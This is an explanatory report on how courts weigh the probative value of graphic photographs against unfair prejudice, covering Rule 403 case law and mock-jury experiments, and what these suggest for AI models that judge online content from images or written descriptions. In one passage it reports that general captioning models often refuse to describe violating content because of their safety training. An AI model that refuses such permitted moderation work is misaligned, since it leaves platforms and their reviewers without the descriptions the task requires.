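# Graphic images as evidence: court rules on prejudice and what they suggest for AI systems that judge content

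## Why seeing an image and being told about it may lead to different judgments

In the United States, a trial judge may keep a relevant photograph from the jury. The usual worry is that a picture of injury or death will move jurors to convict for reasons other than proof of guilt. Psychologists have tested this worry in experiments. Companies that use AI models to review online content now face a similar choice between giving the model an image and giving it a written description of the image.

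In a murder trial, a pathologist might tell the jury that a bullet entered the victim's chest near the armpit and went through a lung, which collapsed and bled. The prosecutor might then show the jury a colour photograph from the autopsy. A juror who listened carefully would already know where the wound was and what it did, but the photograph may still change how that juror votes.

*Forensic pathologist details Tupac Shakur's fatal wounds* (Hill, 2026) reports a pathologist's testimony at the Las Vegas trial of Duane Davis. Prosecutors accused Davis of organising the 1996 shooting of the rapper, and he pleaded not guilty. Jurors saw autopsy photographs as the pathologist explained them, but the trial's video feed left the photographs out, so people following from home only heard her testimony. One of Shakur's cousins said the photographs made him feel "very angry, to say the least", according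 to CBS News' *Tupac Shakur autopsy photos shown at Las Vegas murder trial* (2026). A juror who felt the same anger would have learned nothing from it about whether Davis planned the shooting, because the wounds look the same either way.

Suppose a social media platform forbids violent pictures that people post to shock, but permits them in news reports. An AI judge, meaning an AI model that scores, classifies or rules on content, has to decide whether a post with a photograph of a man bleeding on a pavement breaks this rule. If the judge is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and answers in text, the platform can show it the photograph. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind, in which models read a written policy and a post, gave a decision, and then stated whether the text, the image or both had triggered it.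 Alternatively, the platform can give the judge only a paragraph about a man with a head wound and have it rule on that.

### Gatekeepers, fact-finders and describers

In a jury trial, the jury is the fact-finder, which decides what happened, and the judge is the gatekeeper, who decides what evidence the jury may see. Under Rule 104 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official text of the rules for US federal courts, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and most of the rules of evidence do not apply to that decision. The judge can therefore study a photograph that the jury will never see. If the judge admits the photograph, the jury decides how much weight it deserves, as the UNC School of Government's *Preliminary Questions* explains. In a trial without a jury, one judge fills both roles and may have to look at a photograph to decide whether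 to disregard it.

The witness also contributes to this difference. If the judge keeps a photograph out, a pathologist can still describe the wound to the jury, and the other side can question the pathologist about anything the description left out. The pathologist need not have attended the autopsy. The one who testified in Las Vegas had not, and the examiner from 1996 had died, as Hill reported.

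In an AI pipeline that works from text, a describer does the witness's job. The describer is the person or model that writes a filtered description of the image for the judge to read. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes such a design at Meta for catching misleading advertisements. One model summarizes the advertisement and the web page behind it. A second model, which receives only text, reads the summaries alongside the policy and gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the person who posted the content objects, a platform may offer an appeal to a human reviewer, who may or may not open the original image. A reviewer who decides the matter afresh is a second fact-finder.

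Like a trial judge, the engineers who choose between images and text control what the decision-maker sees. But they can make that choice once for all future posts, whereas a trial judge rules on particular photographs. The describer then chooses which details of each image reach the AI judge, with no opposing lawyer to object.

Those smaller choices can go wrong in more than one way. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a general-purpose summary omits details that the right verdict depends on, so they reward the describer during training whenever its summary leads the judge to the correct answer. *UNIVID* (2026), an account of a captioning model that a video platform uses for moderation, reports that general captioning models often refuse to describe violating content because of their safety training. A describer can also overemphasize harm. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026),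 the instructions tell the describer to choose, without stating it, a category for the image, such as violence or self-harm, and then to list every harmful point, including injuries, blood and weapons. An AI judge that relied on such a text would be reading an account shaped by a category the describer had already chosen. If a lawyer briefed a pathologist that way, opposing counsel could challenge the testimony in cross-examination.

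### What a picture proves, and how strikingly

Evidence has probative value to the extent that it helps to prove or disprove a fact that matters to the decision. The legal scholar Richard Lempert gave this idea a mathematical form. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, asked how probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how probable it would be if the defendant were not. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and an ideally rational juror multiplies the odds of guilt by it:

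new odds of guilt = (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if not guilty) × old odds of guilt

In one of his examples, the odds of guilt start at even. The culprit left type A blood at the scene, and the defendant has type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. The blood types are certain to match if the defendant is guilty and have a one-in-two chance of matching if someone else is, so the ratio is 2 and the odds of guilt rise to 2 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 proves nothing, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

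The ratio depends on the question. An autopsy photograph has a ratio of about 1 for who planned a shooting, but it may have a very different ratio for how the victim died. In a Mississippi homicide case whose appeal opinion FindLaw reproduces, the defendant had told investigators that he hit the victim only a few times. He offered to concede that blunt force was the cause of death, and he did not object to the pathologist's testimony. The prosecution still wanted the photographs to contradict his claim about a few blows, which the concession left open. But the pathologist could tell the jury that the victim had massive fractures of all his facial bones, so the photographs were worth showing only for what they added to that testimony. Similarly, if an AI judge already has a good description, an image is worth showing to it only for what the image adds to the description.

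Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tends to cause a decision on an improper basis. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* gives anger, sympathy and fear as examples. Damaging one side's case is not enough, since all good prosecution evidence damages the defence. US federal judges weigh the danger of unfair prejudice against the evidence's probative value, under a test that favours admitting evidence.

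Presentations also differ in vividness, meaning how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking they are. Photographs are often more vivid than testimony, but some are dull, and "the blows broke every bone in his face" is much more vivid than "blunt-force trauma". Vividness can also be useful. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Justice Souter wrote for the US Supreme Court about the "persuasive power of the concrete and particular". He argued that jurors often need it because sending a person to prison is hard, and abstract statements may not be enough to bring a reluctant juror to an honest verdict. The defendant still won, because the detail in dispute was the name of an earlier crime, and his own admission covered everything the jury needed to know about it. It is unclear whether Souter's argument has any counterpart in AI review. The closest equivalent to a reluctant juror may be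 a model that refuses to process the picture.

### Three effects an image can have on verdicts

A graphic image is one that shows injury, death or suffering in detail. It could change a fact-finder's verdicts in three ways.

An image may add facts that a description leaves out. A description may mention a man with blood on his face but not the film lights behind him, and an AI judge that sees the lights has good reason to rule differently.

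Seeing a graphic image may make a judge more willing to condemn, regardless of the truth of the case. This is a criterion shift, a change in how readily a judge says "guilty" or "violation".

A shocking picture could instead lower discriminability, which is how well a judge separates cases that deserve "guilty" or "violation" from cases that do not. It could do this by drawing the judge's attention away from everything else.

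Suppose an AI judge rules on 200 posts, 100 of which break the rule. The figures are invented to show how the effects differ.

| What the AI judge receives | Rule-breaking posts flagged | Permitted posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Images, if they add facts | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Images, if they make the judge readier to condemn | 90 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
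| Images, if they make the judge worse at telling cases apart | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The number of rule-breaking posts caught rises from 80 to 90 whether the images inform the judge or merely make it harsher. Counting all the flags would single out the harsher judge, which raises 125, but the better-informed judge and the muddled judge both raise 100, the same as the judge that worked from descriptions. Telling all three apart requires comparing their decisions with the right answers.

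Decades ago, Lempert described how a juror could become more willing to convict even if the evidence of guilt stayed the same. He pictured a juror who wants to avoid regret. If the juror would regret convicting an innocent person ten times as much as acquitting a guilty one, it makes sense to convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If convicting an innocent person comes to seem only five times as bad, the threshold falls to 5/6, about 83%, and if the two mistakes seem equally bad, it falls to 50%. Lempert wrote that a gruesome photograph may alter a juror's regrets by a process "entirely devoid of logic".

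He separately discussed the danger that jurors misjudge how much an item proves. Mistaking a likelihood ratio of 20 for 2, or the reverse, can decide a close case, but mistaking 100 for 1,000 will seldom matter because the evidence is strong either way. Which of the three effects this error resembles depends on how it works. If jurors inflate the weight of a photograph by the same amount in every case, they will convict more of the guilty and more of the innocent, just as they would after a criterion shift. But if the photograph leads them to neglect an alibi, their discriminability falls, because they start to treat cases with and without a good alibi alike.

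Psychologists have suggested several ways in which the crowding out might happen. An article for trial lawyers in The Jury Expert suggests that angry jurors may process evidence less deeply and fall back on stereotypes, or may look for whatever fits their anger. Lempert doubted that such muddled thinking occurs on its own. He expected to find it mostly in jurors who were willing to convict on flimsy evidence and did not want to admit it to themselves. He also pointed out that any mistake which changes a verdict can be redescribed as a change in the juror's regrets. That is true of a single verdict, but the two explanations can be told apart over many cases with known answers. Jurors with a lower threshold for conviction will convict more of the guilty as well as more of the innocent, while muddled jurors can convict more of the innocent but fewer of the guilty.

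If images add facts, the AI judge should see them or be given a better description. If they only shift the criterion, and the judge gives scores, an engineer may be able to correct for the shift by moving the cut-off. If they reduce discriminability, no cut-off will restore it, and there is a real case for withholding the image. The rest of this report is about which of these three effects occurs, and whether it occurs in jurors, AI judges or both.

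### Where the comparison between juries and AI models breaks down

Jurors cannot unsee a photograph. The federal rules tell judges to run trials so that, as far as practicable, inadmissible evidence does not reach the jury by any means. The committee note in Justia's *Rule 103* explains that excluding evidence is likely to be pointless if the jury learns of it anyway. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2012) said judges should consider, among other things, whether evidence might impress the jury in an "irrational, but nevertheless indelible way". A judge therefore has to guess a photograph's effect before the jury sees it, and never finds out what the same jurors would have decided without it.

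Researchers get around this by comparing different people. In a mock jury study, volunteers read or watch a trial and give verdicts, and the researchers vary one feature between groups. The Jury Expert describes an experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty in which volunteers read a long transcript about a man on trial for murdering his wife. Some got gruesome verbal descriptions and others got milder ones. They also saw gruesome photographs, photographs without the gruesome content, or no photographs. The milder photographs were needed to tell whether an effect came from the gore or just from having a picture to look at. The American Bar Foundation project *The Probative Versus Prejudicial Effect of Gruesome Photographs in Court* also compares graphic photographs with both words and neutral images, to test whether the graphic ones turn jurors' attention towards evidence that matches their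 emotions. A mock trial built on a single case with no agreed right answer can show that guilty votes went up, but not whether the extra votes were mistakes.

Testing an AI model doesn't require a second group of people. A fresh copy can judge the same case without the picture, and it has no memory of the first run unless somebody deliberately supplies it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used this procedure to check an AI judge that worked from captions. The same model ruled on the same cases under the same rule, once with captions and once with the images attached. This advantage disappears within a single conversation because the image remains part of the model's input, and telling the model to ignore it raises the same doubt as telling a juror to ignore it.

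The two runs also have to match in everything except the image. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested models on text with neutral captions and reported the results alongside published scores from systems that had processed the original media. Those systems had also received different policy information or examples, so the paper presents their scores as context, not as a like-for-like comparison. It also repeated its own tests with captions from three describer models, because the wording and the set of posts with usable captions varied from one describer to another.

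The other limit is that courts worry about photographs largely because of what anger and disgust do to jurors, and whether an AI model has anything like disgust is a question for evidence. The definitions of criterion shift and discriminability don't depend on the answer, because both describe patterns in verdicts. An AI judge might flag more posts when it sees blood only because its training examples paired blood with the label "violation", which would be a criterion shift without any feeling. A model might also write that it finds a picture disturbing without feeling anything, because it learned from human writing, where such sentences are common.

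## The balancing test and how courts apply it to photographs

When a prosecutor in a US federal court offers an autopsy photograph and the defence objects, the judge first asks whether the photograph is relevant. It almost always is, because evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and in a murder trial the prosecution has to prove that somebody died and how.

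Arguments over graphic photographs are usually about Rule 403 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if one or more of six problems substantially outweigh its probative value: unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time, and needless repetition of what other evidence already shows. The law professor D. Craig Lewis pointed out in *Proof and Prejudice* (1989) that the first three threaten the reliability of the verdict, while the rest are administrative concerns. Disputes over graphic photographs are mostly about prejudice, with repetition as a supporting argument.

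The committee that drafted the rule wrote that unfair prejudice means an "undue" push towards an improper basis for decision, "commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one". So an emotional reaction alone is not enough to keep evidence out. Avery (2006), in *Prejudice vs. Probative Value, Philadelphia Style*, says law students find this hard and teaches it with a scene from the film *Philadelphia*, in which a lawyer with AIDS sues his former firm for dismissing him. On the witness stand, he struggles with his shirt buttons and then shows the jury the lesions on his chest. Avery counts pity for a dying man struggling with his buttons as unfair prejudice, because it has nothing to do with why the firm dismissed him. Shock at the lesions is different, because he claims the partners reacted to lesions too.

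In the same note, the committee also advised judges to consider whether the side offering the evidence could prove its point another way, and whether a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use the evidence only for a stated purpose, would likely work. How well jurors follow such instructions is an empirical question.

*Criminal Evidence* (Smith, 2010), a guide for North Carolina judges, sets out the steps for applying the state's Rule 403, which had the same wording as the federal rule until the federal rule was restyled in 2011. The judge first identifies any risks and, if there are none, admits the evidence. Otherwise, the judge weighs the risks against the probative value, considering any alternative evidence and the likely effect of an instruction to the jury. Either way, the judge should put the reasoning on the record so that an appeal court can check it.

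### The tilt towards admission

Under the balancing test, a judge may exclude a photograph only if its dangers "substantially" outweigh its value, so the jury still sees a photograph whose dangers equal its value or are only somewhat greater. The UNC School of Government describes the comparison as "weighted heavily in favor of admissibility". Lewis found the same intention in the rule's history, that the objecting side should have to show that the dangers outweigh the value "by a wide margin". He also quotes a federal appeals court that thought the rule was mainly for weak or repetitive evidence, "dragged in by the heels for the sake of its prejudicial effect".

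The word "may" also favours admitting evidence. According to Lewis, an early draft required judges to exclude evidence whose dangers substantially outweighed its value. The drafters made exclusion optional after critics objected that a requirement would lead appeal courts to interfere too often when trial judges let evidence in. Appeal courts now reverse these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, which Smith explains means a ruling with no reasonable basis in North Carolina. Avery warns his students that a defence lawyer who cannot persuade the trial judge to exclude graphic photographs has only a remote chance on appeal.

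Other common-law countries set the threshold differently, and some are stricter with prosecution evidence than with defence evidence. In Australia's Evidence Act 1995, section 135 resembles Rule 403 and covers evidence from either side, while section 137 covers only prosecution evidence in criminal cases and omits the word "substantially". The Supreme Court of Canada also made prosecution evidence easier to exclude than defence evidence in *R v Seaboyer* (1991). In England and Wales, judges apply section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which concerns the fairness of the proceedings as a whole, and have an older common-law power to exclude prosecution evidence when its prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value.

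| Rule | Whose evidence | When the judge excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal Rule 403 | Either side's | May exclude if the dangers substantially outweigh the value |
| Australia, section 135 | Either side's | May exclude if the dangers substantially outweigh the value |
| Australia, section 137 | The prosecution's, in criminal cases | Must exclude if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs the value |
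| Canada, *Seaboyer* | The prosecution's | Excludes if the prejudice outweighs the value |
| Canada, *Seaboyer* | The defence's | Excludes only if the prejudice substantially outweighs the value |
| England and Wales, section 78 | The prosecution's | May exclude if admission would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to admit it |

Under these rules, a prosecution photograph whose risk of prejudice slightly exceeds its value as evidence would reach an American jury but not an Australian or Canadian one. Australian courts have nevertheless been very willing to admit gruesome photographs. *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), a news release about research at the University of New South Wales, reports that criminal courts in New South Wales had considered excluding such photographs several times and had decided each time that their value outweighed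 the prejudice.

The release quotes two of the judges' reasons. In *R v Bowhay* (1998), Justice Dunford admitted photographs taken after the victim's death because people see "blood and guts" on television and in films week after week, and he could not see why a jury would misuse them. In *R v Allen* (1992), the court accepted that a particularly horrific picture raises the question of prejudice, but said that horror alone is no reason to reject it. The prejudice has to outweigh the probative value. Four years later, a judge relied on that passage at the trial of the serial killer Ivan Milat when he admitted photographs of a victim's skeletal remains. The prosecution wanted to use them to show the savagery of the killing, which it said linked this murder to the others and to Milat.

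*Allen* is a fair reading of almost any balancing test, including the American one. *Bowhay* depends on a factual claim about jurors, and its result is wrong if that claim is wrong. *Bowhay* also shows why the wording of a threshold may matter less than it seems to, because a judge who thinks jurors are used to gore will see almost no danger of prejudice and will admit the photograph under every rule in the table.

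### When words would do

A jury may not need to see a wound that a pathologist can describe. The leading American decision on this kind of substitute evidence is *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), which concerned whether the jury should be told the name of the defendant's earlier crime.

US federal law bars people with a felony conviction from possessing a gun, so the prosecution had to prove that Old Chief had a felony conviction. His was for an assault that caused serious bodily injury. He offered to concede that he had a qualifying conviction so that the jury would not hear what it was for. The prosecutor refused, saying he had the right to prove the case his own way, and the trial judge admitted the record of the conviction.

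Justice Souter, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, held that a judge should weigh a piece of evidence alongside the available substitutes rather than on its own. If a substitute proves the same thing with less danger of unfair prejudice, the judge should discount the value of the original before weighing it against that danger. Here the record of conviction had almost no value after the discount, because the law required only that Old Chief belong to the class of convicted felons, and his admission established that as well as the record did. The name of the crime, however, might lead jurors to reason that a man who had been violent before was probably guilty now. Souter thought this risk especially obvious when the old crime resembles another charge in the current trial. The Court split five to four, with Justice O'Connor writing for the dissenters.

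Souter was careful to keep this an exception to the general rule that a defendant cannot make the prosecution swap its evidence for a concession. One reason for the rule is that "a syllogism is not a story", and a bare statement may persuade less well than the evidence behind it. Another is that if a prosecutor interrupts an account of events to read out an agreed statement, jurors may wonder what someone is hiding from them and hold it against the prosecution.

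Photographs of a victim usually fall under the general rule because the wounds are part of the events on trial, unlike an earlier conviction, which is a legal status the defendant already had. North Carolina's courts don't regard *Old Chief* as binding on them, but they have reached similar results with photographs. In one case that Smith lists, the defendant had formally agreed to the cause of death, and the state's highest court still allowed three close-ups of the victim. Smith calls decisions of this kind "legion". An exception from 1988 suggests how excessive the use of photographs has to be before the court rules against it. The jury saw 35 photographs of a murdered mother and her children on a screen large enough to hold two pictures side by side, each more than five feet across in one direction. The jurors then spent an hour passing round glossy prints, one at a time. The state's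 highest court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this, even with a limiting instruction.

Texas courts used to repeat an even looser rule from a 1972 case, under which a photograph is admissible whenever a verbal description of its subject would be. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected this rule in *Erazo v. State* (2004). A jury had convicted Alex Erazo of murdering his pregnant girlfriend. At sentencing, the prosecution offered a small colour photograph of the 28-week fetus, taken during the autopsy. The trial judge had excluded it earlier in the trial but now admitted it, although no witness was on the stand to explain it.

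The appeal judges held, by six votes to three, that this was a mistake. They weighed four factors: the photograph's probative value, its potential to impress the jury in an irrational but lasting way, the time needed to present it, and how much the prosecution needed it. Only the third favoured admission. The pregnancy and the death of the fetus were relevant to the sentence, but the jury knew about them from testimony and nobody disputed them. A photograph can add to testimony by showing how something looked, but how the fetus looked didn't matter to any question before the jury. The picture could not show that Erazo knew about the pregnancy or that he was the father.

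The majority compared this with cases from other states in which the fetus's appearance did matter. In Mississippi, a photograph of twin fetuses helped show how developed they were, which the prosecution had to prove for a manslaughter charge. In Massachusetts, the size of the fetus bore on whether the defendant could have known that the victim was pregnant. Judge Cochran agreed with the majority and said the picture had "floated into evidence", but she added that it might be admissible in another case, or even in this one with a witness to explain its purpose.

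The dissenters objected that the majority had asked whether the photograph was "substantially more prejudicial than probative". Under Rule 403, a judge "may" exclude evidence if a danger of *unfair* prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The dissenters thought that dropping "unfair" turned the test into a ban on evidence that badly hurts one side. They also argued that, because the rule uses "may", a judge can hardly abuse his discretion by admitting evidence. They said the picture was upsetting because of what Erazo had done, and that a rule against emotional evidence would also bar defence evidence meant to win the jury's mercy.

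The dissenters were right about the wording, but the correction might not have changed the result. If a photograph has almost no value, moderate unfair prejudice is enough to substantially outweigh it. Their point about sentencing is harder to answer. A Texas jury that sets a sentence for an ordinary murder has no specific fact to find. It has to decide how much punishment the crime deserves, and the prosecutor used the picture to argue about that. The majority's approach works better for questions of guilt, where a judge can name the disputed fact and ask whether a photograph bears on it.

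### The gatekeeper has to look

A judge weighing a photograph against a description of it needs to know what the photograph adds, which is hard to tell from the description alone. Federal appeals courts have said so mainly in cases about child sexual abuse material, which trial judges understandably do not want to look at.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, dealt with this in *United States v. Loughry* (2011). The defendant was charged with advertising and distributing illegal images through an online group. The prosecution also wanted to show the jury videos from his home computer, which were much worse than anything in the charges. The trial judge said he was "at somewhat of a disadvantage" because he did not know exactly what was in the videos, but he admitted them based on the prosecution's description, which was little more than a general label. The appeals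 court held that the judge could not have weighed the prejudice properly, since the effect on a jury would depend on how severe the acts were. It advised that "the safest course" is for judges to review disputed evidence themselves, and it faulted the judge for saying that he had done the balancing without explaining how.

In *United States v. Cunningham*, the trial judge had a much fuller description, because the defence had written a graphic one to get the videos excluded. The defence asked him to watch the clips, but he declined, saying that the descriptions were quite telling. Writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, Judge Jordan (2012) concluded that such disturbing descriptions should have alerted the trial judge to the need to see the clips before a jury did. Jordan allowed that a judge may exclude evidence without looking at it if a detailed description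 makes it obvious that the danger substantially outweighs the evidence's minimal value.

The Third Circuit also found that some of the clips should have been excluded. The jury had watched seven, lasting about two minutes in total. The prosecution offered them to help prove that whoever had the files knew what they showed. Jordan reasoned that each clip added less than the one before, because the earlier clips had already helped prove this. Two of the clips were so inflammatory that the risk of prejudice clearly outweighed their value as evidence. The court ordered a new trial.

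A decade later a trial judge tried to use the exception. He ordered the two sides to write joint descriptions of the images, chose not to view the images, and ruled that the jury could hear the descriptions instead. In *United States v. Long* (2024), the Third Circuit overturned that ruling too. Judge Hardiman called written descriptions "imperfect substitutes", and the details of the case support his view.

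One description labelled the person in a photograph as prepubescent. But the jury had to decide whether Long knew that the images showed minors, and he might have claimed that he thought she was a young-looking adult. From the label, jurors would learn what the describers had concluded about her age, but they would still have to guess what Long could have seen. The other problem was that the parties had not described the short video montage the prosecution was offering. They had described the four longer videos it came from, including conduct that did not appear in the montage, so the judge had ruled on material that was not being offered.

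Both mistakes could easily happen when an AI judge relies on a describer. Just as a court has a duty to look at the photographs, engineers have to compare a sample of the descriptions with the images to tell what the AI judge is missing.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong ruling

Lewis thought the tilt towards admission was unconstitutional in criminal cases when the prosecution offers the evidence. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the US Constitution requires proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Lewis argued that this must also limit the rules of evidence, because there is no point in demanding near-certainty from jurors while giving them material that makes their decisions less reliable. He was concerned that such material could change how much proof jurors require to convict, as well as lead them to get the facts wrong.

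Under Rule 403, the accused has to show that the danger of the evidence substantially outweighs its value. When the judge is unsure, the jury sees the evidence, and the accused is harmed if it misleads them. Lewis proposed reversing the test in criminal cases, so that the prosecution would have to show that the value substantially outweighs the danger.

Utah courts already applied a similar test to gruesome photographs. The Utah Supreme Court recounts the history in *State v. Met* (2016). In 1983 it had said that such pictures were generally inappropriate if the prosecution could readily and accurately convey the same information by safer means. By 1988 it presumed that the danger of a gruesome photograph of a homicide victim's body substantially outweighed its value, unless the prosecution could show that the value was unusual. Under later cases, the judge first decided whether a photograph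 was gruesome, considering factors such as colour, enlargement and whether it showed the victim as found at the scene. If it was gruesome, the prosecution had to show that its value substantially outweighed the risk. If it was not, the defendant had to show that the risk substantially outweighed its value.

When a photograph's value and danger were about equal, a judge who called it gruesome therefore had to exclude it, while one who called it merely unpleasant had to admit it.

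In *Met*, the court abandoned the special test because Utah's Rule 403 does not mention gruesomeness or put any extra burden on the side offering a photograph. The party that wants to exclude a picture now has to show that its danger substantially outweighs its value, whatever the picture looks like. Judges may still consider colour or enlargement, but only as part of the ordinary weighing. The court then upheld the admission of two photographs in a case about a child's murder. Neither showed blood or open wounds, and both helped to prove disputed parts of the charge. The trial judge had found that they were not gruesome, so they would probably have been admitted under the old test too.

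The usual reply to Lewis, drawn from *Old Chief*, is that jurors need the whole story to reach an honest verdict, and that a prosecutor who has to justify every upsetting exhibit may end up presenting a murder as a series of agreed statements. This is a good argument against letting the defence strip a case of its detail. It is weaker for photographs that only repeat what a witness has already told jurors, which are mostly the ones Lewis's test would exclude. A fair trial also doesn't seem to require the same threshold for both sides, since Canada and Australia have managed with a stricter one for the prosecution. Still, the force of Lewis's objection depends on how much gruesome photographs distort verdicts. If they mostly have little effect on jurors, the tilt towards admitting them does the accused little harm.

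The Supreme Court has not adopted Lewis's view, but the Constitution does set an outer limit on prejudicial evidence. In *Andrew v. White*, an Oklahoma jury convicted a woman of murdering her estranged husband, and a court sentenced her to death (Dixon, 2025, *Case Summary*). According to the National Law Review, the prosecution had introduced extensive evidence about her sex life and her failings as a wife and mother, and the state later conceded that much of it was irrelevant. A federal appeals court ruled against her because it thought the Supreme Court had never established a general rule that prejudicial evidence could violate due process, the guarantee of a fair legal procedure.

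In January 2025 the Supreme Court corrected this by seven votes to two, as SCOTUSblog's *Andrew v. White* records. The Court held that, by the time of Andrew's trial, the law already clearly allowed a defendant to obtain relief if evidence is "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair". It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether her trial had been unfair.

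The court did not base its ruling on graphic photographs. A defendant could still cite it in a case about photographs, but would have to show that they made the entire trial unfair, which is much harder than showing that a judge struck the wrong balance over one exhibit.

### Three photographs and a disputed intent

An invented case shows how the test works when a judge applies it carefully. A man admits that he shot his business partner, and nobody disputes that the bullet killed the partner. The defendant says the gun went off by accident while he was taking it out of a drawer across the room from his partner. The prosecution says he walked up to the victim and fired on purpose. Its pathologist will testify that the gun was less than two feet away, because the skin around the wound has small powder marks. An expert for the defence will say the marks are scrapes from the victim's fall.

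The prosecution offers three autopsy photographs. One shows the victim's face, one shows the opened chest with the damaged lung, and one is a close-up of the skin around the bullet hole.

The photograph of the face is barely relevant. It confirms who died, which nobody disputes, and the face would look the same after an accident as after a murder, so the photograph's likelihood ratio for intent in Lempert's formula is about 1. The photograph is also likely to arouse pity and anger. Even a cautious judge could find that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its small probative value.

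The photograph of the opened chest shows how the bullet killed the victim. The pathologist can explain that in two sentences and the defence accepts it, so the photograph mainly repeats the testimony in a more distressing form. The judge therefore has good grounds to exclude it as well. The case for admitting it would be stronger if the experts disagreed about the angle of the shot and the bullet's path through the lung could settle the question.

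The close-up passes the balancing test because the firing distance is in dispute and the experts disagree about what the marks look like, so their appearance matters. Avery gives almost the same example, of a pathologist who cannot properly explain a conclusion about firing distance without showing the jury the wound and the marks around it. Suppose that marks like these appear in nine out of ten shots from under two feet, but that a shot from across the room followed by a fall leaves similar-looking marks only one time in ten. The likelihood ratio for a close shot is then 9. A close shot wouldn't prove intent by itself, because a gun can also go off by accident at close range, but it would contradict the defendant's account. The close-up may upset jurors, though less than the other photographs would, and the judge can tell them to use it only to decide the distance.

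The result depends on what the two sides contest. If the defence conceded that the shot came from less than two feet away, the close-up would lose much of its value, as the record did in *Old Chief*. The prosecution could answer that it may normally choose its own evidence, and many judges would agree. Many would admit all three photographs, and most of those rulings would probably stand because appeal courts rarely interfere.

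### What judges assume about jurors

Rulings on photographs are good evidence of how judges reason but much weaker evidence about jurors, because the judges disagree and have little to check their views against. Justice Dunford thought television had hardened people to gore. In 1988 the Utah Supreme Court thought gruesome photographs were especially likely to distort a jury's deliberations. It dropped its special test in 2016 because of the wording of the rule, not because it had learned anything new about juries. The judges in *Loughry* worried that the worst videos came at the very end of the prosecution's case, shortly before the jury began to deliberate. That sounds plausible, but they could not find out whether the timing mattered.

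Appeal courts also have to estimate a photograph's effect when they decide whether an error is serious enough to overturn a conviction. The Seventh Circuit asks whether the average juror would have found the prosecution's case significantly less persuasive without the improper evidence. In a later Third Circuit case, the judges agreed that disturbing images should have been kept out but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, according to CA3blog's *Third Circuit finds that misconduct by prosecution doesn't warrant reversal*. We can't tell from that ruling whether the jurors convicted because of the images or had made up their minds before seeing them.

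The cases that reach appeal courts are also not a representative sample. Prosecutors in the United States generally cannot appeal against an acquittal, so published opinions include few cases in which a jury saw a gruesome photograph and acquitted. Someone who read only these opinions would overestimate how often juries convict after seeing such photographs.

*Erazo* offers rare evidence of how jurors reacted to a photograph. In his closing speech, the prosecutor told them he knew that most of them had not wanted to look at it. The photograph evidently upset them, but some may have looked away, and the record can't show whether the sentence would have been shorter without it. Lempert (2001), in *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, treated *Old Chief* as a source of questions for research on real juries, since the Supreme Court had relied on assumptions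 about how jurors think. *Bowhay* and Utah's old presumption could also be sources of such questions, because they imply opposite predictions about what happens when one group of jurors sees the photographs and another does not.

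## Mock-jury experiments comparing photographs with words

If Justice Dunford was right that jurors would not misuse photographs of a dead body, mock jurors who see such photographs should convict about as often as those who do not.

In *Impact of Graphic Photographic Evidence on Mock Jurors' Decisions*, Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff (1997) gave 120 Canadian students a detailed transcript of a murder trial. Some also saw colour photographs of a real murder victim, others saw black-and-white ones, and a control group saw no photographs of the victim. Guilty verdicts were about twice as common in each photograph group as in the control group.

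The students who saw the photographs reported more distress and more physical reactions. But the groups differed little in how much they thought photographs had influenced their verdicts, and they felt equally strongly that they had acted fairly. A judge would therefore have learned very little by asking these jurors whether they could put the photographs out of their minds.

The doubling is evidence against Justice Dunford's view, but it has at least three possible explanations. The photographs may have given the students information that the transcript left out. The gore may have upset them enough to make them convict. Or a case with pictures may seem stronger than one without, whatever the pictures show.

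### Any photograph, or only a gruesome one

*Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) separated the effect of gore from the effect of having pictures by showing some participants neutral photographs. The 102 participants, psychology students in Australia, read about a man accused of murdering his wife. The gruesome version of the text added detailed descriptions of the wounds to the victim's neck, and each version came with no photographs, neutral ones or gruesome ones.

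The wording had no effect on convictions, but the photographs had a large one. The published percentages fit groups of 34 students, which gives these counts:

| Photographs | Voted guilty | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| Neutral | 13 of 34 | 38.2% |
| Gruesome | 14 of 34 | 41.2% |

The university's news release, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict*, said that gruesome evidence makes jurors up to five times more likely to convict. That is roughly the ratio of the conviction rate among students who saw gruesome photographs (41.2%) to the rate among those who saw none (8.8%). But students who saw neutral photographs were already more than four times as likely to convict as those who saw none. Their conviction rate was 29 points higher, and gruesome photographs raised it by only three more. In the release, Bright concluded that courts should exclude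 gruesome evidence, but his figures suggest that replacing a gruesome photograph with a neutral one would have reduced the number of guilty votes by only one.

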